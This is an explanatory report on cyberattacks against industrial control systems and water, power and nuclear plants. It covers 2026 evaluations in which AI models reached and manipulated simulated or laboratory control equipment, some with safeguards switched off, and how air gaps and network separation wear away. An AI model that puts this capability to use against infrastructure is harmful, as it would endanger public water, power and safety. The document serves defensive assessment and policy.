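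At the Oldsmar water treatment plant, an operator saw the set point for lye, which is used to make water less acidic, jump to more than 100 times its normal value. The operator changed it back at once. The county sheriff announced a cyberattack, and officials added that the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and would have had to pass other checks first. In 2023, the former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar still appears on many lists of attacks, but if the manager is right, it is only evidence of operator error.

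The attempt on Jordan's wheat silos had no known physical effect either. Grain keeps for months if it stays cool and dry, so staff would presumably have had days to notice a problem with the silos' controls. Many industrial processes are slow enough to give people time to respond, but electricity is an exception.

### Lasting damage has mostly needed knowledge of the process

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant fail while the operators' screens looked normal. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there around the start of that year, and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought Stuxnet could have been the reason. The malware acted only on the arrangement of equipment at Natanz, so its makers must have known the plant in detail. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel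 had tested it on similar centrifuges.

The German government's cybersecurity agency described another destructive case in 2014. Intruders had prevented a blast furnace at a steelworks from shutting down properly, which caused massive damage. The agency noted that the intruders knew about industrial control and production processes as well as computer security. It never named the steelworks, so outsiders can't check the account.

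Even well-prepared intruders have failed. In Saudi Arabia, intruders got into a petrochemical plant's safety system. Disabling it could have removed the last automatic protection against an explosion or a toxic leak, but they made an error that caused it to shut the plant down. They apparently had expert help, since in 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute for helping to build the tools.

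Something similar may have happened in Kyiv in 2016, in a blackout that lasted about an hour and for years looked like a smaller repeat of the one in 2015. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the intruders had intended the equipment to be damaged when engineers restored the power, but that their own mistakes prevented it. If he is right, luck was a large part of why the attack did so little harm.

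The attackers who targeted Poland's energy sector also wanted to destroy things. *Energy Sector Incident Report 2025*, by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson and notes that they came during snowstorms and low temperatures, shortly before New Year's Eve. They hit office computers and industrial equipment. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, and an attack on a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers failed to cut off the heat. There was no blackout and the national grid stayed stable, according to a January government statement cited by Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial team of a Russian security company. The attackers ruined some control equipment, which owners can replace, but not the turbines.

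The attacks on French shops fit this pattern less well. On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders interfered with refrigeration at about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports extensive food losses and at least 15 fires. The same group caused only moderate disruption at several small hydroelectric plants. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) describes an earlier attack that made a refrigeration unit fail at an Israeli food plant.

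A refrigerator is much simpler than a cascade of centrifuges, and many shops have similar ones, so an intruder who understands one can affect hundreds. By contrast, the makers of Stuxnet had to study one particular plant. The need for process knowledge therefore protects mass-produced equipment, whose manuals are often public, much less than it protects unusual and complicated plants. An AI model that could supply the missing knowledge would weaken that protection further.

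Staff limited the damage in France. *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the attack affected 80 of the 2,000 shops in the Coopérative U chain, and that most of the 80 kept their food cold. A second wave in early November hit three sites of France's national blood service and businesses in at least 11 European countries. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service's alarms detected the change in temperature. Staff regained control of some cold rooms and moved the blood out of others, and the service reported no losses.

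### The 2026 attacks on American water systems

The largest recent campaign against industrial equipment in the United States came after several warnings. In April 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency warned in a joint advisory that hackers affiliated with Iran were getting into equipment at drinking water and wastewater systems, and had disrupted it in some cases (EPA, 2026).

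In late July, coordinated attacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. On 30 July, CISA (2026) reported a significant increase in attacks on water utilities' programmable logic controllers. The intruders had locked operators out of some controllers and cut others off from the network. CISA said this had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes. It urged owners to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) also reports that some utilities took their systems offline and ran them by hand.

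When pressure in water pipes falls, dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks, so utilities tell customers to boil their water until tests show that it is clean. A boil-water notice therefore doesn't mean that anyone has poisoned the water. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, lists pressure loss and flooding at some facilities but says officials had found no evidence that drinking water was unsafe.

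In August, CISA reported that it had seen malicious activity from the campaign against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July alone. The count includes targeted systems whether or not they were disrupted, and one utility may own several. These systems are a small share of what attackers could have tried. Censys counts more than 40,000 exposed industrial hosts in the United States, though only some belong to water utilities.

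SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that, according to CISA, none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. This is hard to reconcile with weeks in which towns were boiling water and running pumps by hand, unless CISA meant the country's water supply as a whole, where the disruption was small.

Reports differ on how many states had water systems attacked. Early reports mentioned at least seven. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* raised this to at least 12, based on unnamed sources, and SecureWorld names six of them: Minnesota, Michigan, South Dakota, Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama. CISA had not published a full list. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) shows that the figure of 26, which appeared in November, counts states with utilities that had signed up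 for help from the Water Watch Center, which opened in August, rather than states attacked. More than 100 systems had contacted the centre, but these are not necessarily the roughly 100 that CISA saw under attack.

It is less clear who was responsible. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an industry memo that mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence linking the country to the Minnesota attacks. CBS News reports that officials suspect hackers backed by Iran. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* says that CISA named no attacker, and treats a report blaming a single Iranian state group as speculation.

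France has been more definite about the attacks on its own shops. On 9 November it blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Martin explains that American agencies had already identified this unit as CyberAv3ngers, the group they blame for attacks on American water utilities in 2023. That makes it an obvious suspect for the July 2026 attacks, but its record of similar attacks doesn't prove that it carried them out. Iran routinely denies such operations.

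### Four days without a British power plant

Also in July 2026, a cyberattack reportedly took a British power plant offline for four days. The story came from The Telegraph, and other newspapers repeated it in late August. The Brussels Times' *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* (2026) says the authorities have withheld the site's identity for security reasons and the outage didn't affect the national supply. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) calls the plant a small-scale generator.

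An incident probably did occur, since the UK NCSC received a report and the government alerted other energy companies. Iran's involvement is less certain. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, describes the hackers as suspected Iranians, while The Brussels Times' headline omits that qualification.

The length of the four-day outage is weak evidence of how badly the attack damaged the plant, if it damaged it at all. A small generator can stay off while its owner investigates, because other plants make up for the lost output. The Ukrainian distributors, whose blackouts were much shorter, had to restore power to homes quickly.

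### Stoppages that start in the office

In many of the most expensive stoppages, nobody sent a command to industrial equipment. In May 2021, criminals locked computers on the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down itself, in case the malware spread to the controls. It restarted the pipeline after five days, but by then drivers had rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of petrol stations had run dry. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

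The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks in September and October 2025 after a cyberattack made it shut down its computer systems. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British group of experts that assesses such events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. Ransomware stopped operations at ports and airports in much the same way.

Yearly totals support this, provided it is clear what they count. Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, and the news site ICS STRIVE count publicly reported, deliberate attacks that had physical consequences in industry. They found 68 in 2023 and 76 in 2024, and most were ransomware. An attack that stops a factory counts even if it never reaches a controller. The increase is too small to show a trend, particularly since companies may have disclosed more attacks in 2024.

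A login to a company's office systems could therefore be enough for an AI agent to stop the company's plant. The company itself may shut down equipment as a precaution when it can't tell how far an intruder has got.

### Running equipment by hand

After intruders cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, the distributors restored it within hours by sending staff to the substations to work the switches. But the intruders had damaged the control system so badly that the companies ran parts of their networks by hand long afterwards. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many American power companies had no manual backup, so a similar attack there might have taken longer to fix.

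In March 2019, ransomware locked computers around the world at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, and the company switched to manual work. Workers kept many plants going with printed instructions, and some retired employees came back to help because they remembered how to do the job without computers. Other plants stopped or ran well below capacity. Manual work reduced the losses, but the company still put the cost of the attack at hundreds of millions of kroner.

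In March 2026, EPA told American water utilities that earlier attacks by hackers linked to Iran had forced some systems to return temporarily to manual operation. Water systems suit manual operation fairly well because a full tank can supply a town for hours while someone drives to the pump. But a small utility may have only two or three employees, who have to keep visiting every site, including at night, until the controls work again.

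An incident is much harder to handle when one organization has to attend to many sites at once. In Minnesota, more than 30 systems went wrong, but each had its own staff. A single company whose pumps all failed on the same day would have to choose which to visit first, and the maker of a million home inverters would be far worse off if they all failed together.

Manual operation may also become harder to fall back on. Few practitioners in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey were sure they could run manually for more than two days. Norsk Hydro's retired workers won't always be available, and a plant designed around automatic control may have no hand-operated valves.

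### Why the record may be too reassuring

Only about a dozen public cases in 25 years involve intruders who clearly caused, or nearly caused, serious physical harm through a control system. With so few cases, one large disaster would completely change the conclusions we can draw from them.

Owners also have reasons to keep quiet. The British shutdown became public only a month later, through a newspaper. In August 2026, eight months after the attack, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that the attackers had targeted a second heat and power plant. Surveys that promise anonymity find far more incidents. In the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, about 73 of 330 respondents reported an incident, nearly as many as the 76 attacks that Waterfall found worldwide in 2024. The survey includes incidents with no physical effect, so the numbers aren't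 directly comparable, but the public count is almost certainly too low.

Other errors make attacks look more serious than they are. Hackers exaggerate what they have done, and Oldsmar may not have been an attack at all. Minor incidents are probably also the easiest to hide, which would make the public cases worse than average.

A more serious problem is that attackers may be holding back. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure companies' networks for at least five years, apparently so they could cause disruption in a future conflict. China denies this. TechRadar mentions an Iranian-backed group that breached California Water Service and said it "chose not to disrupt water access". That claim is weak evidence on its own, because a group that had tried and failed might say the same. But fear of retaliation does give governments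 a clear reason to hold back, though it matters less once a war has started. The Brussels Times notes that Iran has stepped up its cyberattacks on Western countries since its current war began.

Attackers have rarely caused lasting damage, and restraint can explain only part of this. The Norwegian river would have carried the water whatever the intruder wanted, and the Polish attackers failed to cut off the heat even though they were trying to destroy equipment. An AI agent that made a mistake would not be held back by fear of retaliation, but it also wouldn't be trying to cause damage. The harm would depend largely on whether someone noticed in time and could still operate the equipment by hand.

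## How AI models perform on industrial systems

Intruders have mostly needed to understand an unusual or complicated plant before they could do it lasting damage, and few people know both computer security and, say, chemical engineering. An AI model might supply the missing knowledge. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in simulated networks, in laboratories with real equipment and in written plans. An intruder has to get through a network to the controls and then know what to do with them. Most of the tests measure the ability to reach the controls better than the knowledge of how to use them.

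### A simulated industrial network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps, some on ordinary computers and some in the control system, and a model must finish all seven to complete the range. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could break in. The network is also small, and nobody defends it.

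| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models released August 2024 to February 2026 | Seven models | The newest averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, with a best of three |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not completed |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Not completed |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that the newest were the first to complete any steps reliably. However, the low scores are weak evidence that models lacked industrial knowledge. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers, so its failure didn't necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 stopped in the same part, according to The Decoder.

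The later version of Mythos Preview completed both parts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that this was a newer version of a model AISI had already tested, so a large jump in ability doesn't always need a new release. But ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

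That appears to be the latest published result for the industrial range, and it is probably out of date. AISI has since built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier corporate range and, unlike in that range, the designers did not plant a route in.

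Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) explains. Despite its name, it doesn't involve power stations. But earlier models got stuck on ordinary computers on the way to the industrial range's simulated control system, so the newest models would presumably do better on that range too. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

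### Moving real equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy and defence contractor, let AI models operate physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. The systems were unfamiliar to the models, which adapted when blocked. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

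Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that the AI reached the network and manipulated the equipment within 16 minutes, while Townsend gives that time only for reaching the network. The difference hardly matters to a small utility with nobody watching its screens at night, because an intruder could go unnoticed for much longer than that. The intruder at the Norwegian dam went unnoticed for about four hours.

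A test on a real motor is stronger evidence than a simulation because people can see whether the motor turns. But starting or stopping a pump doesn't show that a model could damage it, since staff do both every day without harming the equipment. A perfect score on Booz Allen's eight scenarios also doesn't show the limit of the models' ability. AI may be able to handle most industrial systems, or the scenarios may have been too easy.

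Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one model of programmable logic controller (PLC) to another. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the work ended with the device unusable.

That would be a failure for an intruder who wanted quiet control of a pump, because they would have lost the controller and alerted the owner, but one who only wanted to stop the pump might have succeeded. Hundreds of dollars is very little for a criminal group or a government, though the cost might add up if they had to start again for every type of controller.

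### Plans on paper

In the largest of these tests, which involved no equipment, the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out how to achieve particular objectives. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the research included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to write a complete plan.

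| Models | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Top three | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Surprisingly, the best foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, beat three models that Frenos considered more advanced. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because 2,520 attempts come to about 250 per model if Frenos divided them evenly. Safeguards may be part of the explanation, since a model that refuses to plan an attack fails the test regardless of its ability. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check this or repeat the test.

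A model's written plan is weaker evidence of its ability than getting a motor to move, because someone has to judge whether the plan would work. A plan that looks complete can still contain a mistake that would be obvious as soon as it was tried on the equipment. A mistake spoiled even the well-prepared attack on the Saudi petrochemical plant. Plants also change over the years in ways that the documents don't record, so a plan based on good information may not match the current plant.

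The planning experiment tests whether a model can connect a physical goal with the equipment that would achieve it, which the other experiments may not test. Three models that do this 90% of the time would help an intruder who knows computers but not water treatment, even if an expert had to correct the models' plans.

### What American agencies saw in August 2026

There is much less evidence from real intrusions. In August 2026, a month after the attacks on American water systems, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued a joint advisory about people using AI-written software for reconnaissance against industrial controllers in the United States. The agencies said this use of AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working attack software. They thought these people were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later.

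The agencies gave no figure for the reduction, and they did not link the AI-written software to any physical damage. They mainly meant the expertise needed to write software for industrial controllers, which is different from understanding the machinery itself. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a Kaspersky review in which understanding the machinery still separated the few damaging attacks from the rest.

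The advisory shows that people outside laboratories have found AI useful for this work. Dragos mentions another case, an AI-assisted intrusion into a Mexican water utility. Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, uses it to separate actual changes in industrial threats from hype.

### Do the tests exaggerate?

AISI's industrial range had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange*, a June 2026 paper, tested AI agents on several simulated networks. When the networks had defences, the agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs, so an owner watching for those signs would have had a chance to respond. The agents also often missed hidden ways in, gave different results when a test was repeated, and failed at tasks that required several steps after a break-in.

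Some practitioners expect agents to be stealthier than this. Paul Shaver, head of operational technology at the security company Armadin, told Sabin that agents can already study a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. The two views are compatible, because studying a network is harder to detect than taking control. Many plants would detect neither, since few practitioners in the SANS Institute's 2025 survey had good monitoring of their remote sites.

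A clumsy agent could still do harm. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt essential services. Forescout's ruined controller is a small example.

Laboratories also leave out the people who run a plant, such as the operator at Oldsmar who reversed the strange set point. They hold at most a sample of the equipment in use. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*, which advertises the company's industrial security laboratory in Virginia, acknowledges that real plants contain a variety of specialised equipment. Models that can handle eight scenarios may still struggle with a 30-year-old controller whose manual was never put online.

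Booz Allen, Frenos and Forescout have a commercial reason to report alarming results, since they sell security products or services and may gain customers when plant owners worry about AI. That is a good reason to want the models named and the tests repeated by others. The results are still worth considering because AISI, which sells nothing, has also found rapid improvement.

### Or do they understate what AI can do?

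Harry Thomas, co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that his researchers had guided the models with a relatively simple setup, and that a better one could have made them more effective. The setup made a large difference in an earlier test by Booz Allen, which ranked 18 models in September 2026 by how well they attacked a computer network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, but its result changed so much when Booz Allen paired it with extra software that The Next Web headlined its article *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

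Spending more on computing also improves performance. In AISI's comparison of seven models, letting a model process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, which means that money can partly replace expertise. This may be the most important detail in the comparison for judging whether AI lowers the knowledge barrier.

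Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The estimate is rough because it comes from small, self-contained tasks rather than industrial systems, and only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more.

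In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models matched the best closed models released four or five months earlier on a set of these tasks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection, since someone who runs a model on their own computer can often remove them.

The tests are strong evidence that AI reduces the skill needed to get through a poorly defended network and send commands to industrial equipment. The evidence that AI can replace detailed knowledge of an unusual plant is much weaker. Frenos' plans are some evidence that it can, but nobody has published a test in which a model worked out how to cause lasting damage to a complicated process while its normal operators were on duty. Such a test would be expensive and dangerous to run on a real plant, so the evidence may stay weak even if models get better at this.

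### Finding the flaws first

Network owners can also use AI models to find ways into their own networks. AISI tried several models on its own live systems, and they found critical flaws that nobody had noticed before, which AISI has since fixed. Having models read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise, so engineers had to sort the real problems from the rest.

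British government departments ran a similar pilot and fixed all the critical flaws it found, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. Officials concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how well departments fitted it into their existing security work. People still had to check the findings and decide what to fix first.

Those trials involved ordinary computer systems. For industrial systems, a team led by Carsten Maple at the University of Warwick has built a chatbot that helps security teams protect control systems. UKRI's *AI chatbot to help cybersecurity teams protect infrastructure* calls it the first of its kind. Booz Allen reports that its defensive methods cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in testing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Booz Allen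 sells products for this purpose, so this figure deserves as much caution as the alarming ones it reports.

Anthropic expects that better models could help both attackers and defenders. In industry, attackers may benefit sooner, because a plant may have to wait weeks for a planned outage to install a fix that an office could often install overnight. Sabin reports that many operators are also short of staff and money and can't tolerate the disruption that testing and upgrades might cause. If a model finds a flaw in a controller that has to keep running until the next outage, the owner's best option may be to make sure nobody can reach the controller.

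## Systems kept off the network

Owners who want to keep outsiders' commands away from a piece of equipment have four main options, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Separation | What can pass | Who maintains it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical or hardwired protection | No commands from software | Mechanics and electricians | Regular tests, sometimes with the plant shut down |
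| Air gap | Only what people carry in or out | The plant's staff and visiting contractors | Travel, extra staff and slower updates |
| One-way gateway | Data out, nothing in | Network staff and the gateway's maker | Special hardware, and no remote control through it |
| Filtered connection | Whatever the rules allow, often in both directions | Network staff, often with a contractor | Cheap to install, but needs constant attention |

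Many plants combine several of these, because a mechanical device usually guards against only one danger.

### Protection without software

In a simple pressure relief valve, a spring holds a disc over an opening in a tank. If the opening measures 5 square centimetres, contents at 10 bar above the outside pressure push on the disc with a force of 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50 kg person. To make the valve open at that pressure, a technician tightens the spring until it pushes back equally hard, then seals the adjustment. If the pressure rises further, the disc lifts and lets some of the contents out, whatever the control software does.

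An AI agent that controlled every computer at the plant could still raise the pressure until the relief valve opened, which might stop production. But it couldn't hold the relief valve shut. If there were a motorised valve between the tank and the relief valve, the agent could close that instead, so plants normally avoid having one there or lock it open.

Hardwired protection does the same job with electricity. For example, a float switch wired directly into a pump motor's circuit can cut the power when a tank is nearly full, and the programmable logic controller (PLC) can't override it.

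These devices protect only against dangers their designers foresaw. A relief valve can't detect the wrong dose of a chemical in drinking water. It can also corrode and stick, so technicians have to test it.

Many plants also have a programmable safety system. It can respond to more complicated conditions, but an intruder could change its software, as intruders tried to do at the Saudi petrochemical plant. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends dividing the network so that someone who gets into the ordinary controls can't reach the safety system.

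### Air gaps, gateways and firewalls

Software updates reach an air-gapped system on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. Careful operators scan these on a separate computer first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance with American and other agencies, points out that the scanning computer may stop getting updates during a long isolation, so it could miss new malware.

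The guidance also distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physically separate networks share no switches, routers or computers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a system and keep it running. A plant could have its own cables and still fail soon after disconnection, for example if its controllers get the time from an office server or its operators' logins depend on an office directory.

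A typical one-way gateway has a light transmitter on the plant's side of a fibre-optic cable and only a receiver on the outer side. No command can travel back because the outer side has no transmitter. But ordinary network software relies on a reply confirming that each message arrived, so programs on both sides have to imitate the replies. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed gateway can disrupt a plant by dropping these exchanges.

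An older method sends each reading out as an electric current on its own wire, with a stronger current for a higher reading. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, lists these analogue interfaces among the one-way methods for getting data out of a plant's control systems.

A firewall filters traffic by rules. It might let one office server request tank readings and block everything else. Staff tend to add exceptions over the years, which weakens the protection. Owners can also divide one physical network into virtual ones by changing its settings. The Australian Signals Directorate considers this "minimally effective" and accepts it only as a temporary measure.

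### How nuclear plants separate safety from control

Nuclear plants have some of the strictest network separation of any industry. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Several independent channels, often four, measure conditions such as pressure and temperature. If two of the four detect a value beyond its limit, the system cuts the current and the rods fall into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure also releases the rods.

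The fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so the plant still needs cooling, which in most existing reactors requires working pumps and valves. The rods alone therefore don't protect a reactor from someone who controls the rest of the plant.

US design rules for nuclear power plants require the protection system to be separate enough from the control system that it can still work after a control system failure. The two may share some sensors, but only if the connection doesn't significantly impair safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard similarly calls for the systems to be separated, not interconnected, or independent enough to prevent interference. The agency's standards bind a country only if it adopts them.

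A separate 2009 rule covers cyberattacks. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts a plant's systems into levels and lets data flow only outwards from the two most protected levels. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that 54 of the 55 operating plants based their security plans on an industry template instead, which the NRC accepts. The guidance and the template each list 147 security controls. The audit describes the plants' critical systems as isolated from outside networks, including the internet.

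### From analogue to digital protection

Most American reactors date from the 1970s and 1980s, and many still have analogue protection systems. An analogue circuit compares the voltage from a sensor with a fixed reference voltage and opens a relay if the sensor voltage passes that limit. The circuit has no program to alter, so someone has to open the cabinet to change the limit.

Owners are replacing these circuits partly because spare parts are hard to find. In 2011, Oconee in South Carolina became the first American plant to install a fully digital protection system on a reactor. The owner of Limerick in Pennsylvania applied to make a similar change in 2022, and the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia have had digital protection from the start.

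A digital system can be just as isolated as an analogue one, but if its four channels all run the same software, one error could disable them all. Britain's Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, therefore has a second protection system that doesn't use computers, and the design of Hinkley Point C also includes a non-computerised backup. The United States became more flexible in 2023, when the NRC began letting applicants use risk analysis to argue that they don't need an automatic backup of a different design.

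Remote operation would be a bigger change. Some developers of very small reactors want to run them with few or no operators on site. In March 2026, the NRC published new licensing rules, called Part 53. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the rules are optional and less prescriptive than the older routes, and PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* says they allow remote operation and reduced staffing.

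A remotely operated reactor needs a connection that accepts commands, which a gateway that only lets data out can't provide. Its designers could still keep the shutdown system entirely local, or let the remote operator shut the reactor down but not override its protection system. Part 53's cybersecurity rule, eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, scales the required cybersecurity to the possible consequences of an attack. A small reactor that could release little radiation might therefore need less cybersecurity than a large one.

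The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed letting new applicants under the older routes choose this rule too. It would also cut about 19% of the controls in the NRC's guidance, so that the guidance focuses on safety and security rather than general good practice.

### What inspectors and surveys have found

Between 2022 and 2025, NRC inspectors visited each nuclear plant about every two years and found hundreds of deficiencies. Two rounds at 55 plants is about 110 inspections, so they probably found an average of about two or more deficiencies per inspection. These are not necessarily broken air gaps, because a deficiency can involve procedures as well as equipment. The inspector general's audit reviewed the inspection programme, which it judged fundamentally robust, but did not test the isolation itself.

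From 2026, the NRC inspects each plant's cybersecurity every three years, which reduces the number of inspections from 27 to 19 a year. Each team also has one contractor instead of two. Under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), a team normally examines three critical systems in about 70 hours, but it can spend about 45 hours if the plant runs its own realistic security test. The team could miss a forgotten connection elsewhere in the plant.

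Official incident reports don't settle the matter either. The NRC says no plant has ever filed a report under its special rule for cybersecurity events, but this is because plants have used the ordinary safety and security reports instead.

Outside nuclear power, the evidence for complete air gaps is much weaker. In 2011, Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security told Congress that hundreds of assessments at private companies had never found a control network fully separate from the office network. The average company had 11 direct connections between the two. These companies weren't a random sample, and some of the connections may have been well protected. In 2026, Forescout found that only 13% of industrial network segments were fully isolated, but it counted segments rather than plants, so the two findings can't show a trend.

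Some nuclear plants meant to be isolated have also had outside connections. Chatham House, a British think tank, interviewed 30 practitioners for a 2015 report and found that some nuclear facilities had internet connections their managers didn't know about. In January 2003, a worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the analogue backup kept working. The incident happened six years before the NRC's cybersecurity rule, so it is weak evidence about American plants today.

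Malware can also cross an air gap without a network connection, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, probably on a USB stick. In 2016, the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found common malware on a computer linked to its fuel-handling equipment and on 18 removable drives. The computer had no internet connection, so the malware couldn't contact its makers. An air gap therefore makes it much harder for an intruder or an AI agent to control equipment step by step, but a program that needs no further instructions can still do damage.

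### Why separation wears away

Maintenance is one reason that systems meant to stay off the network end up connected to it. A contractor who installs a modem to fix an urgent fault may leave it in place for the next fault. Engineers also need to move updates and settings into the plant, and a permanent connection is easier to use than a USB stick.

Managers' demand for data also weakens the separation between plant and office networks. A connection for reading a pump's vibration doesn't need to accept commands, but a two-way link is often cheaper than a one-way gateway, and someone can later start using that link for control. Running controllers as software on a shared server weakens separation too, because the plant may come to depend on the same storage, backups and administrators as the office.

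Wanting to use AI can be a reason to reconnect isolated systems. After cyberattacks in 2013, South Korea made financial companies keep their internal networks separate from the internet. In August 2024, its financial regulator announced it would relax this requirement, partly so that companies could use generative AI services, most of which run in the cloud.

### Where governments want it back

CISA and other American agencies published their guide to zero trust in operational technology in April 2026. Under zero trust, a system checks each request for access, even when it comes from a user or device already inside the network. The agencies consider physical separation useful but warn that "air gaps can be bridged", and they tell owners not to buy equipment that relies on an air gap alone. They also recommend that each part of a plant be able to keep working without outside networks. Many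 old controllers can't check who is sending a command, so owners have to put the checks in front of those controllers.

CISA went further in May with an initiative urging owners to prepare to run essential services while disconnected. The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks* reports that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, named AI as a primary concern behind the initiative. Matthew Hartman, a security expert, told The Record that some state hackers are now so deeply embedded that removing them can't be the only strategy.

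The joint guidance that followed in July gives the example of a fictional electricity transmission company, which disconnects in stages as a threat grows:

1. It blocks remote workers from the industrial network.
2. It blocks remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts all connections between office and industrial systems.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' industrial systems.
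5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each step. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one may not reveal everything it depends on. It also advises owners to keep a printed copy of the plan.

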